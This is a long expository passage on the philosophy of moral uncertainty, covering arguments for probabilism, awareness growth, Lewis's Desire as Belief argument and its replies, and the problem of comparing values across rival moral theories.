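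The argument must also allow for the possibility that basic moral truths are necessary. If utilitarianism is necessarily false, anyone who bets on it is bound to lose, but she isn't irrational. The philosopher Anna Mahtani proposed in 2015 that a loss is sure, in the relevant sense, only if it would occur on every interpretation of the non-logical words in the claims. The sentence stating utilitarianism comes out true on some interpretations, so a bet on it is not a sure loss. Alice's set of bets loses on every interpretation, and she would lose £110 on one that made both versions correct.

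### Credences that are closer to the truth

The accuracy argument, which doesn't involve money, assumes that the aim of belief is accuracy and measures how far a person's credences are from the truth. One common measure is the Brier score. To calculate it, we take the difference between each credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), square the differences, and add them up. In this form, lower scores are better. The table compares Alice's original credences in the demanding and lenient theories with a pair that sums to 1.

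| Credences (demanding, lenient) | Score if the demanding theory is correct | Score if the lenient theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.55 | 0.75² + 0.55² = 0.865 | 0.25² + 0.45² = 0.265 |
| 0.35, 0.65 | 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845 | 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 |

The second pair is more accurate whichever theory is correct, and Alice can work this out without knowing anything about ethics. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that for any set of credences that breaks the axioms, some set that obeys them is more accurate in every case. They also proved that no alternative is more accurate in every case than a set that obeys the axioms.

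The result depends on how we measure accuracy. If we added up the plain differences instead of their squares, both rows of the table would score 1.3 if the demanding theory is correct and 0.7 if the lenient theory is, so Alice would gain nothing by changing. Defenders of the argument allow only "strictly proper" measures, under which a person with coherent credences always expects her own to be more accurate than any others. Plain differences fail this test, because someone with a credence of 0.25 in the demanding theory and 0.75 in the lenient one would expect a total error of 0.75 if she kept those credences, but only 0.5 if she became certain of the lenient theory.

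If the correct moral theory is true in every possible world, certainty in it is more accurate in every world than any other credence, and the accuracy argument would require everyone to be certain of it. Vallinder avoids this by adapting Mahtani's proposal, so that one set of credences counts as better than another only if it is more accurate under every interpretation of the claims.

Some philosophers also deny that accuracy is all that matters in a belief. Vallinder doubts that moral beliefs have some further virtue that other beliefs lack. Understanding may be such a virtue, since many philosophers think there is something wrong with adopting moral views on someone else's word, however reliable that person is. But it is hard to see how wanting to understand morality could justify credences of 0.25 and 0.55 in two theories of which exactly one is correct.

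### Judgments that imply probabilities

A representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences among options meet certain conditions (for example, she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C), we can represent her as maximizing expected utility, with a probability function for her credences and a utility function for her values. The argument for probabilism adds that rational preferences meet these conditions.

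Alice's preferences are a poor guide to her moral credences, since she might prefer the meal to the bed nets because she doesn't care much about morality. In 2015 the philosopher Stefan Riedener therefore replaced preferences with judgments about which option is morally better, given the person's uncertainty. Suppose Alice judges two options equally good overall, though one is 10 points better on theory 1 and the other is 30 points better on theory 2. If she weighs the theories by their probability, her credence in theory 1 must be 0.75, because 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30.

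The calculation works only if both theories score the options on the same scale. If we doubled the scores under theory 2, Alice's credence in theory 1 would be about 0.86. Some theories don't assign scores. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help a stranger, but it makes little sense to ask which gap is larger. Other theories hold that some values, such as pleasure and beauty, can't be compared. Riedener's theorem applies only if every theory a person takes seriously can be compared with the others in value, so Vallinder finds it unconvincing as a general argument. Restricting it to comparable theories would exclude several of the most prominent ones. The argument also commits people to maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which is more controversial than probabilism. According to Christensen, many committed probabilists take arguments from preference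 most seriously, and Vallinder accepts that someone who relies on them alone could reasonably reject probabilism about morality.

Another kind of representation theorem makes no use of value and starts from judgments that one claim is at least as likely as another. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed four conditions on such judgments in 1931:

- they are transitive
- for any two claims, the person judges at least one of them to be at least as likely as the other
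- adding the same alternative to two claims does not change which is more likely
- nothing is less likely than a contradiction or more likely than a tautology.

By the third condition, if Alice finds utilitarianism more likely than Kant's ethics, she must also find "utilitarianism or contractualism" more likely than "Kant's ethics or contractualism". De Finetti thought that anyone who met these conditions could be represented by a probability function, but Charles Kraft and colleagues found a counterexample in 1959. In 1964, Dana Scott gave a stronger but much less intuitive condition that guarantees such a function when the number of possibilities is finite. Vallinder thinks this approach makes a better case for moral probabilities than Riedener's theorem does, because it doesn't require moral theories to share a scale of value.

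### Sets of probabilities

The second condition, which requires Alice to compare every pair of moral claims, is the hardest to defend. Someone who can't say whether utilitarianism is more likely than Kant's ethics doesn't seem irrational. We could require only that Alice be able to fill in the missing comparisons without contradicting herself. Under some further technical conditions, a set of probability functions can then represent her comparisons. She considers one claim at least as likely as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high a probability as the second.

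Vallinder suspects that this is needed more often in ethics than elsewhere. Physicists have determined Planck's constant to at least ten significant figures. If utility and equality both matter morally, no one is likely to determine the exchange rate between them as precisely, and a single probability function over possible rates would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

A drawback of using a set of probabilities is that it can leave a decision unsettled. With the scores from Alice's original decision, the meal is the better choice only if her credence in the demanding theory is below about 4%. If her credences range from 2% to 25%, the meal is better on some of them and the nets are better on others, so she needs a further rule to decide.

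A very wide set of credences may also prevent a person from learning. Suppose Alice knows nothing about a theory, and we represent her by every credence strictly between 0 and 1. She then gets evidence that is four times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Conditionalization raises a credence of 0.2 to 0.5 and one of 0.5 to 0.8, but lower credences rise to replace them, so the new set still contains every number between 0 and 1. Vallinder argues that one influential account, on which a lack of evidence requires imprecise credences, leads to this result for almost every claim. He concludes that imprecision may be permissible without being required. Philosophers also dispute whether imprecise credences are compatible with the accuracy argument, and some argue that no reasonable measure of accuracy favors them.

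### Theories nobody has thought of

Even if Alice's credences must obey the axioms, they apply only to theories in her sample space. If the space contains only the demanding and lenient theories, P(Ω) = 1 requires her to be certain that one of them is correct, though the true theory may be one that nobody has formulated.

Philosophers call it "awareness growth" when a person considers a possibility for the first time. The person's space of possibilities can grow in two ways. Refinement divides an existing possibility, as when Alice realizes that the lenient theory could count duties to friends or leave them out. Expansion adds something that none of the existing possibilities covered, such as a third theory.

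Conditionalization doesn't tell Alice what to do in either case. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that it applies only when a person learns that a proposition she had already considered is true. When Alice hears of a third theory, T₃, she hasn't learned that any event in her space has occurred. Later evidence can't give her a credence in T₃ by conditionalization either, because she has no earlier credence in it to update. Including T₃ from the start with a credence of zero wouldn't help, because no evidence could raise that credence.

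One solution is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Alice could give 0.2 to the demanding theory, 0.6 to the lenient theory and 0.2 to the catch-all. When she hears of T₃, she might move 0.15 to it from the catch-all and leave 0.05 for theories still unknown. This turns every expansion into a refinement. Critics object that she would have to assign a credence to a proposition she doesn't understand. In ethics, calculating expected choiceworthiness also requires a score for each option under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't provide these scores. Conditionalization also doesn't determine whether she should move 0.15 or 0.01.

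De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), replies that the case against catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth, which it treats as refinement. If so, Alice can keep an ordinary probability space, although she still needs a way to choose her credences.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called Reverse Bayesianism, on which the ratios between a person's old credences should stay the same when she becomes aware of a new possibility. If Alice has credences of 0.25 and 0.75 in two theories and then gives 0.2 to a new one, her old credences should shrink to 0.2 and 0.6. Steele and Stefánsson give a counterexample. You see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning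 you a surprise party, which hadn't occurred to you. You now have less reason to suspect an affair, but no less reason to think that they are just good friends, so the ratio between those two credences should change.

The same can happen in ethics. Alice might favor the lenient theory only because it explains why she needn't give away all her savings. If she hears of a third theory that explains this equally well, she could reasonably take most of the credence she gives it from the lenient theory rather than the demanding one. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that no plausible restriction on Reverse Bayesianism gives the right results, and that we need to consider the attitudes people were already disposed to have towards propositions they were unaware of.

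*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) takes arguments that agree on how to respond to evidence and applies them to awareness growth. In that case the arguments support different rules, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. The paper concludes that rationality constrains how we respond to awareness growth much less than how we respond to evidence.

### Changing one's mind by argument

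Some moral learning does fit conditionalization. Vallinder gives the examples of hearing a trusted person's opinion and feeling unexpectedly guilty, if one takes guilt to be a sign of wrongdoing. He also considers the track records of theories. Jeremy Bentham used utilitarianism to argue for equal rights for women and for decriminalizing homosexual acts, while Kant condemned homosexuality and held that husbands possess their wives much as they possess objects. Anyone who thinks Bentham was right about these issues could count this in favor of utilitarianism, although Vallinder warns that the difference might only reflect the two men's temperaments.

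People also change their moral views by thinking. A common account of how they should do so is reflective equilibrium. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describe it as taking one's existing moral convictions seriously unless there is specific reason to doubt them, and looking for general principles that would explain why they are true. One may then revise either the convictions or the principles in light of the other. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) examines the evidence on whether such reasoning causes moral progress in practice and concludes that we have no idea.

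The probability axioms constrain which credences in moral theories and in judgments about particular cases someone can hold together. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and hears Philippa Foot's example of a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Her credence that the surgeon would be acting wrongly is 0.9. Utilitarianism implies that killing the healthy person is right, at least if we ignore side effects, so the two claims exclude each other and her credences in them can't add up to more than 1. She could lower her credence in utilitarianism to 0.1, lower her credence that the surgeon acts wrongly to 0.4, or lower both by smaller amounts. The axioms require her to change at least one of these credences but don't determine which, or by how much.

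If Alice's space already included the surgeon's case, her credences were incoherent before she heard the argument, and the argument exposed the mistake. Conditionalization can't represent her discovery, because it applies only if she has already drawn every logical consequence of her views. If the case was new to her, her awareness has grown, and conditionalization doesn't apply either.

Vallinder suggests describing the change in two steps. Alice first adds the new claims to her space without changing her old credences. She then reflects on how the claims fit together and revises her credences, perhaps by Jeffrey conditionalization, which shifts credence among alternatives without making her certain of any of them. Steele and Stefánsson reject two-step accounts of awareness growth in general because the second step would be an "odd, spontaneous learning event". Their objection seems weaker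 for moral reflection, since it takes time to work out what a principle implies and whether one can accept it. But Jeffrey conditionalization requires the new credences in the alternatives as an input, so it doesn't determine how much the surgeon's case should change Alice's credences.

Two people could therefore start with the same credences, hear the same argument and end up with very different ones without either breaking a rule. Vallinder thinks this freedom may be appropriate. His definition of reflective equilibrium also includes someone who divides her credence evenly among ten very different theories, though he suggests we could tighten it by requiring her to have a high credence in one theory that would survive further evidence.

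## Goodness as a fact in each world or as a rule covering all worlds

To act on her moral credences, a person needs desires that follow them. The more confident she is that something is good, the more she must want it. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996) that no rational person's desires could always follow her beliefs in this way. He was defending David Hume's view that no belief rationally requires a desire, but his argument also seems to count against choosing between options by the probability that each is good.

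Weatherson (2018) examines this threat in *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*. He opposes what he calls "moral uncertaintism", the view that people have an overriding duty to maximize what they reasonably believe is good, and he used to think Lewis had shown it was incoherent. He now thinks Lewis's argument fails, but that anyone who accepts the view must still choose how to weigh an option and what to include in a possible world.

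### Lewis's argument

Let A be a factual proposition, such as "Alice buys the nets", and let A° be the proposition that A is good. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everything is either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0. V(A) measures how much Alice wants A to be true. If she wants things exactly as much as she believes them to be good, then

V(A) = P(A°)

Lewis calls this thesis Desire as Belief. If Alice is 70% confident that buying the nets is good, her desire to buy them has strength 0.7. The argument needs three more assumptions. Below, w is a possible world, and V′ and P′ are Alice's values and credences after she learns that A is true.

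- **Additivity:** the value of A is the average value of the worlds, weighted by their probability given A, so V(A) = Σ V(w) P(w | A).
- **Invariance:** learning A does not change the value of any single world, so V′(w) = V(w).
- **Conditionalization:** for any proposition B, P′(B) = P(B | A).

Invariance looks safe because a world already specifies everything that bears on its value, including what is good. The argument then runs as follows:

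1. P(A°) = V(A), by Desire as Belief.
2. V(A) = Σ V(w) P(w | A), by Additivity.
3. This equals Σ V′(w) P(w | A), by Invariance.
4. This equals Σ V′(w) P′(w | A), by Conditionalization. Alice is now certain of A, so conditionalizing on it again changes nothing.
5. This equals V′(A), by Additivity applied to her new values and credences.
6. V′(A) = P′(A°), by Desire as Belief, which must still hold after she has learned A.
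7. P′(A°) = P(A° | A), by Conditionalization.

The first and last lines give P(A°) = P(A° | A), so A and A° are independent. Learning that somebody did something can therefore never change anyone's confidence that it was good.

Weatherson thinks this is already absurd. Suppose Alice trusts a colleague's moral judgment and is 50% confident that the colleague ought to report their employer's mistake. If she learns that the colleague did report it, she should become more confident that reporting it was right.

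Lewis then argued that even someone who treats A and A° as independent can't continue to do so. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) presents this step by asking what happens when a person learns "A or A°". *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) uses "not both A and A°" instead. The table shows both cases for a person who starts with equal credence in each of four possibilities.

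| | Before | After "A or A°" | After "not both A and A°" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A is true and bad | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A is false and would be bad | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Credence in A° | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Credence in A° given A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two rows agree before the person learns anything and disagree afterwards. Such evidence is fairly ordinary. Someone who knows a government minister well might tell Alice that the minister didn't resign if resigning was the decent thing to do, which amounts to "not both". Desire as Belief can therefore hold after every such lesson only in trivial cases, such as when a person has already ruled out one of the four possibilities. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, say that anyone who holds on to the thesis is "epistemically paralysed". They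 add that requiring desire only to be close to belief, or proportional to it, doesn't help, since the gap between the two can be large.

Williams doubts the assumption that a coherent person stays coherent whatever she learns. Perhaps nobody could learn "A or A°" and nothing else. But if we rule out only mixed propositions like this, the seven steps still lead to independence, because they require only that Alice learn A. To block the argument, the objection would have to cover ordinary facts too, and it is hard to see why learning that Alice bought the nets should make anyone incoherent.

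### Two ways to weigh an option

Hájek and Pettit report that in his second paper Lewis split Desire as Belief into two claims. One is the independence of A and A°. The other is

V(A) = P(A° | A)

This equation makes Alice's desire for A match her confidence that A is good given that it happens. Weatherson points out that someone who accepts it can reject independence, so Lewis's argument refutes an equation they never held. Broome (1991) had already replied similarly in *Desire, belief and expectation* that people should want things in proportion to their expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. Broome's account requires only beliefs about the goodness of complete outcomes to move a person. Williams suspects that many of Hume's opponents think believing "giving this money to charity is good" should also move her.

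Weatherson shows that the choice of equation can affect what a person should do. In his example, a person called Hero has to choose between options A and B, which are more attractive than her other options. She is known to be very good at choosing A-type actions, so if she does A, everyone will be certain that it was good. She has no special skill with B-type actions.

| Option | Credence that it is good | Credence that it is good, given that Hero does it |
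|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Weatherson calls the two ways of acting on moral credence evidential and causal. On the evidential version, people should maximize P(A° | A), so Hero should do A. On the causal version, they should maximize P(A°), so Hero should do B.

The numbers for A are consistent only if Hero is at most 50% likely to do A. Suppose the probability is 20%, and let x be the credence that A is good given that Hero does something else. Then 0.5 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × x, so x = 0.375. So if she decides against A, that is some evidence that A was the wrong choice.

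The names come from Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. You can see $1,000 in one. The other is opaque, and the predictor has put $1 million in it only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. Under evidential decision theory, you should take just the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and whatever that is, taking both gets you $1,000 more.

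Weatherson thinks we should hope that a friend in this situation takes one box, and similarly that Hero does A. But an observer's reason to hope for A may not be a reason for Hero to choose it. It would be strange for her to do A because doing it would show that it is good. If she chose for that reason, it is hard to see how she could be an expert about A-type actions, and then her choice would no longer be evidence that A is good. This suggests that the last column of the table describes how an observer should see Hero, and that she would be mistaken to use it when deliberating. Weatherson still prefers the evidential version, but adds that his intuitions may not count for much, since he rejects both versions.

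Weatherson (2019), in *Desire as Belief and Moral Newcomb Problems*, describes this as an unexpected choice for people who treat moral doubt like factual doubt. The formula for expected choiceworthiness uses the agent's credence in each theory, not her credence given the option she takes, so it belongs with the causal version. The two credences are the same in Alice's case, because her buying the meal is no evidence about whether the demanding theory is true.

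Weatherson (2019) argues in *Normative Externalism* that Hero should do whatever is in fact good. Russell (2020), in a review also titled *Normative Externalism*, retells a case from the book. A woman doesn't know whether a mid- to late-term abortion is morally like killing a three-year-old. She can help a friend get one, report her to the authorities or do nothing. Doing nothing is the safe option, like drug A in Jill's case. Weatherson says that she should nevertheless help or report her friend, depending on which is actually right. Russell replies that we can at least excuse people who do the best they can with the evidence they have and should have.

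### Can causal decision theory avoid the result?

Additivity is the rule of evidential decision theory, so a causal theorist can reject it. Causal decision theory also averages the values of worlds, but it weights each world by how probable it would be if the agent were to do A:

U(A) = Σ V(w) Pᴬ(w)

Williams uses the Kennedy assassination to explain the difference between Pᴬ(w) and P(w | A). If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did. But if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would probably have survived.

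Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that Hume's opponents can escape Lewis's argument by adopting a version of causal decision theory. Lewis's argument depends on V(A) staying the same when a person learns A. Under Additivity it does, because the weights are already conditional on A. Causal weights, however, can change when the person learns A. For example, if you learn that you took only the opaque box, you become more confident that it contained the million, and therefore that taking it would make you rich.

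Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choices, but he held that evidential decision theory correctly measures how much people want things. If you woke up the day after facing Newcomb's problem and had forgotten your choice, you would hope that you had taken one box. Williams reports that Byrne and Hájek object to separating what people want from what they should choose. It seems odd to say that someone who wants A to happen, all things considered, and could easily make it happen would be irrational to do so.

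Williams shares this discomfort but argues that Lewis's result returns anyway, depending on how we calculate Pᴬ. There are three common methods.

One method lists "dependency hypotheses", each specifying what depends causally on the agent's act. If the agent is certain which one is true, Pᴬ(w) equals P(w | A), and the seven steps still hold for her. Another method uses chances. If the agent knows all the chances, we can derive a similar independence claim, that the chance of A° equals its chance given A, and that claim fails in the same way.

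The third method, called imaging, takes Pᴬ(w) to be the probability that w would be actual if A were true. Desire as Belief is consistent on this method, as long as "A is good" means "if A were true, things would be good". But Williams thinks using imaging leads to terrible choices. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets for flipping a fair coin a billion times, and will send you to hell if it lands heads every time. If you refuse, you get one sweet. On some leading theories of conditionals, including Lewis's, it is true that if you flipped the coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time. Imaging then assigns hell zero probability, so it implies that you should accept the offer. Williams concludes that causal decision theory doesn't help to defend Desire as Belief.

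A causal theorist may be able to answer the argument from dependency hypotheses. Hero's choice doesn't affect whether A is good, so each hypothesis could include A° or its negation. Someone certain of the true hypothesis would then already be certain whether A was good, so independence would hold trivially. Weatherson admits that he has not worked out a good way to understand A° in a causal model.

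Byrne and Hájek also suggest two replies that don't depend on causal decision theory. Lewis's argument may apply only to extremely idealized agents, or decision theory may be unable to express what Hume's opponents believe.

### A meaning of "good" that moves with the speaker

Lewis assumes that A° is the same proposition before and after a person's credences change. Desire as Belief requires the probability of this one proposition to match the desire for A in every possible state of mind. Hájek and Pettit call Lewis's assumption a loophole and propose that A° may be a different proposition for each state of mind. If a change in Alice's credences would make V(A) differ from the probability of the old A°, "A is good" may come to express another proposition, whose probability still matches V(A).

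Some existing ethical theories have this feature. On the view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "A is good" means that the speaker approves of A, so it expresses different propositions when Alice says it and when Jill does. Similarly, if the right act is the one that maximizes expected goodness by the agent's own credences, those credences help to determine what "right" means when applied to her.

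Lewis had anticipated the idea and objected: "It's too easy, and no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory." If A° can be any proposition whose probability happens to equal V(A), there will almost always be one, but we would have no reason to think it was the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy victory is still a victory, and that the theories they describe place real limits on what A° can be.

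Such a view also makes it unclear how people could disagree about ethics. If Alice says that buying the nets is good and Jill denies it, each is reporting her own attitudes, and both reports could be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that speakers may assume their minds work alike, so that a difference in attitudes is a sign that someone has made a mistake. But then Alice wants to know who has made the mistake, and she would presumably like to divide her credence between the possible answers. To do that, she needs a proposition that stays the same when she changes her mind.

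### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List keep the meaning of "good" fixed. They represent each possible world as a pair, with one part for the non-evaluative facts and another for the evaluative ones, much as Vallinder paired worlds with moral theories. They then assume that the two parts are independent:

P(world) = P(its facts) × P(its values)

If A concerns only the facts and A° only the values, the two are independent, as Lewis's argument requires, and they remain so whatever other facts a person learns. Desire as Belief and Invariance can then both be true. Learning "not both A and A°" would still break the equality, but that proposition mixes facts with values, so Bradley and List exclude it.

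Most everyday claims about what is good, such as "buying the nets is good", depend partly on the facts. Bradley and List therefore think that the least objectionable version of Desire as Belief applies only to complete descriptions of the facts. Their assumption also has the drawback of preventing facts about chickens from bearing on Sophie's moral credences.

Bradley and List deny that Invariance holds when facts and values aren't independent. In their example, athletes who are good at the high jump and poor at the 100 meters would prefer worlds in which the standard for a good decathlete favors high-jumpers. If they learned that they were going to run a fast 100 meters, they might prefer a standard that favors sprinters. Learning this would then change how they ranked complete worlds. Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only where one of its premises is implausible.

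Other critics also reject Lewis's assumptions. According to *Desire, expectation, and invariance*, Invariance is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. The paper still refutes every version of Desire as Belief with only two levels of goodness, and it does so without assuming Invariance. In *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Campbell (2017) claims that Lewis's own principles show that one of his essential assumptions is false.

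These replies leave people free to act on their moral credences. They also show how much depends on what a possible world specifies about value, which is the other choice Weatherson describes.

### A value for each world

Weatherson's simplest proposal is that a world is a pair ⟨d, m⟩, where d describes the relevant facts and m is 1 if things are good in that world and 0 if they are bad. Suppose the only relevant fact is whether it rains tomorrow, so d is either T (it rains) or F (it stays dry). That gives four worlds, and Hero has a credence of 1/4 in each.

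She then hears an argument that convinces her that rain would be good. She rules out ⟨T, 0⟩, the world in which it rains and things are bad, and conditionalizes.

| World | Before | After "T would be good" |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨T, 1⟩: rain, good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| ⟨T, 0⟩: rain, bad | 1/4 | 0 |
| ⟨F, 1⟩: dry, good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| ⟨F, 0⟩: dry, bad | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Credence in T | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Hero's credence that it will rain has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although she has heard nothing about the weather. As Weatherson says, that doesn't seem right.

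The fall isn't a form of pessimism. If Hero had become convinced that rain would be bad, she would have ruled out ⟨T, 1⟩, and her credence in rain would also have fallen to 1/3. So if she knew that she was about to learn whether rain would be good or bad, she could predict that she would come to think rain less likely whatever the answer. A coherent person who updates by conditionalization on the answers to a question can't expect her credence to move in a known direction. (A rule for machines called conservation of expected ethics makes a similar demand of credences about what is good.)

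The problem is that the two lessons are compatible. A world where it stays dry specifies only how good that dry day is, not how good rain would be, so neither lesson rules it out. In effect, "rain would be good" and "rain would be bad" are both true in every dry world.

Hero could avoid the fall by not conditionalizing on moral lessons. She could instead move the 1/4 from ⟨T, 0⟩ to ⟨T, 1⟩ and leave her credence in the dry worlds unchanged. Her credence in rain would stay at 1/2, all of it on a world in which rain is good.

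Weatherson thinks abandoning conditionalization somewhat undermines the idea that Hero's distribution over these worlds is a belief. He shows that we can translate any such distribution into ordinary beliefs and desires. Hero's belief in a description is her total credence in the worlds that contain it, and her desire for it is the share of that total that goes to worlds where things are good. Before the argument, her belief in rain and her desire for it are both 1/2. If she moves the 1/4 as described, her belief stays at 1/2 and her desire rises to 1. A follower of Hume could say that the argument changed only what Hero wants.

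But the failure of conditionalization is weak evidence on its own. Weatherson notes that people don't update by conditionalization on beliefs about themselves and their place in the world, such as what time it is, and we still call these beliefs. The translation is also useful because it shows that the four-world model is consistent if ordinary evidential decision theory with bounded values is.

### A rule for every description

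The alternative is to replace the number m in each world with a rule that gives a value to every description, including those that are false in that world. With two descriptions and two values, there are four rules. Each rule can be paired with either description, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 worlds. Suppose Hero has a credence of 1/8 in each. When she learns that rain would be good, she rules out every world whose rule makes rain bad, whether or not it rains there.

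| Rule | Worlds with rain (T) | Worlds without rain (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and dry weather would both be good | 1/8, then 1/4 | 1/8, then 1/4 |
| Only rain would be good | 1/8, then 1/4 | 1/8, then 1/4 |
| Only dry weather would be good | 1/8, then 0 | 1/8, then 0 |
| Neither would be good | 1/8, then 0 | 1/8, then 0 |
| Total | 1/2, then 1/2 | 1/2, then 1/2 |

Four worlds remain, each with credence 1/4. Rain falls in two of them, so Hero's credence in rain stays at 1/2. The two lessons now exclude each other, because each rule makes rain either good or bad.

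Credence in a fact should sometimes change after a moral lesson. Suppose the fact is whether Hero does A, the kind of action she is good at choosing. With the earlier numbers, observers have a credence of 0.2 that she does A and is right to, and a credence of 0.5 that A is good. If they learn that A is good, their credence that she does it should rise to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Rules can represent this rise because a person's credences can connect rules with facts. Simple pairs of a description and a value can't represent it, because nobody gave any credence to the world in which Hero does A and things are bad. Ruling out that world changes nothing, so the credence that she does A stays at 0.2.

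These worlds are similar to Vallinder's and Gibbard's pairs. If one rule is necessarily correct, six of the eight worlds are impossible. Weatherson accepts this because he uses worlds only to represent what a person might believe.

The number of worlds also grows quickly. With ten descriptions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules and 10,240 worlds, compared with 20 simple pairs. Weatherson's main worry, however, comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of the part it plays in producing behavior. If each world includes a rule, two people can have different credences but be disposed to do exactly the same things.

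For example, suppose Ann and Ben each have a credence of 1/2 in rain, and each treats the weather as independent of the rules. Ann divides her credence equally between "both would be good" and "neither would be good". Ben divides his equally between "only rain would be good" and "only dry weather would be good". Both have a credence of 1/2 that rain would be good, and the same credence that dry weather would be. They would accept the same bets on the weather and be equally willing to pay for rain, even after hearing the same forecast. In the simpler model they have identical credences, 1/4 in each of the four worlds.

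Ann and Ben do differ in how they would respond to a moral argument. If someone convinced them that rain would be good, Ann would conclude that dry weather would be good too, and Ben that it would be bad. A functionalist could count this as a difference in their dispositions, which would make the drawback of using rules smaller than Weatherson suggests. But the functionalist would still need to explain, in terms of behavior, what it is to be convinced that rain would be good. Weatherson mentions a second possible drawback, that nobody has yet found a way to translate the model with rules into ordinary decision theory that stays consistent as people learn.

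He doesn't claim that either difficulty refutes moral uncertaintism. They count against the evidential version only for someone committed to both conditionalization and functionalism, and there may be a third model that nobody has built. He adds that the causal version faces a different puzzle.

Rules seem the better choice for anyone who wants to treat moral doubt as a kind of belief. With rules, one can learn that something would be good without learning whether it will happen, as people do whenever they compare options before choosing. The Kennedy agent's meta-utility function already works this way, so the agent can learn the value of cake without becoming less confident that it will have some.

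## Putting the values of rival theories on one scale

An agent that is certain of one moral theory can choose between options using that theory's scores alone, but one that divides its credence between several theories has to add their scores together. The sum is meaningless unless all the scores are in the same unit. Alice's choice between bed nets and a restaurant meal shows how much the unit matters. In the lower half of the table, the lenient theory's scores are ten times those in the upper half.

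| | Demanding theory (credence 0.25) | Lenient theory (credence 0.75) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 40 | 8 | 16 |
| Meal | −60 | 12 | −6 |
| Nets, lenient scores × 10 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| Meal, lenient scores × 10 | −60 | 120 | 75 |

Alice should buy the nets on the original scores and the meal on the new ones. The verdict changes once we multiply the lenient theory's scores by more than about 8.3, even though multiplying them doesn't change the theory or how it ranks the two options.

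### Why a ranking does not come with a unit

If a theory ranks gambles as well as sure outcomes, and its ranking satisfies certain axioms, the ranking also determines how large one gap in value is compared with another. For example, it can determine that the step from A to B is twice the step from B to C. But any set of scores V that fits the ranking can be replaced by aV + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Adding b changes the average for every option equally, so it doesn't affect how the options compare. Multiplying by a changes how much influence the theory has, and the ranking doesn't determine which a to use.

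In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden shows how extreme the effect can be. In the example, a person is sure that only happiness matters but unsure whether total or average happiness measures how good a world is. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise from 6 billion x to 12 billion x, a gain of 6 billion x, while the average would fall by only x/2. If we use these changes as the scores, the person should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness is the right measure.

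We could multiply the average by 12 billion, so that the two theories have equal stakes in this case. At equal credences, the total view would then prevail whenever halving average happiness produced more than 24 billion people, and the average view whenever it produced fewer. Every multiplier implies a threshold like this, and Hedden argues that neither theory gives a reason for choosing one threshold over another.

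*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* considers one theory on which happiness is the only source of value and another on which the only source is the cultivation of virtue. Neither theory contains a rate for exchanging happiness for virtue, because each gives value to only one of them.

### The unit as a design decision

The agent in the Kennedy example does not have to find an exchange rate, because the designer of its meta-utility function stated every value in euros. Suppose the designer had used cents for the Oswald worlds and euros for the rest. The agent would still have a single utility function that it could maximize. But with pie at 900 and cake at 800 in the Oswald worlds, and pie at 9 and cake at 10 elsewhere, it would choose pie until its credence in Oswald's guilt fell below 1 in 101, instead of switching to cake at one half as in the original version.

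A meta-utility function therefore always yields a verdict, but this doesn't show that the verdict is right. Alice has to find the exchange rate between two theories, if one exists, whereas the designer chooses it. No evidence can lead the agent to correct the designer's choice, because the rate is the same in every world the agent considers possible.

Making the agent uncertain about the exchange rate as well does not spare the designer a choice, because averaging over rates requires first deciding which theory's unit stays fixed. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that a point on the lenient theory's scale is worth 1 point or 20 points on the demanding theory's. If she measures everything in the demanding theory's points, a lenient point is worth 10.5 on average. The nets are ahead by 0.25 × 100 = 25 on one theory and the meal by 0.75 × 4 × 10.5 = 31.5 on the other, so she should buy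 the meal. If she measures everything in the lenient theory's points, a demanding point is worth either 1 or 0.05, which averages 0.525. The nets are then ahead by 25 × 0.525, or about 13, against 3 for the meal, so she should buy the nets. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations, and only the choice of unit changes what she should buy.

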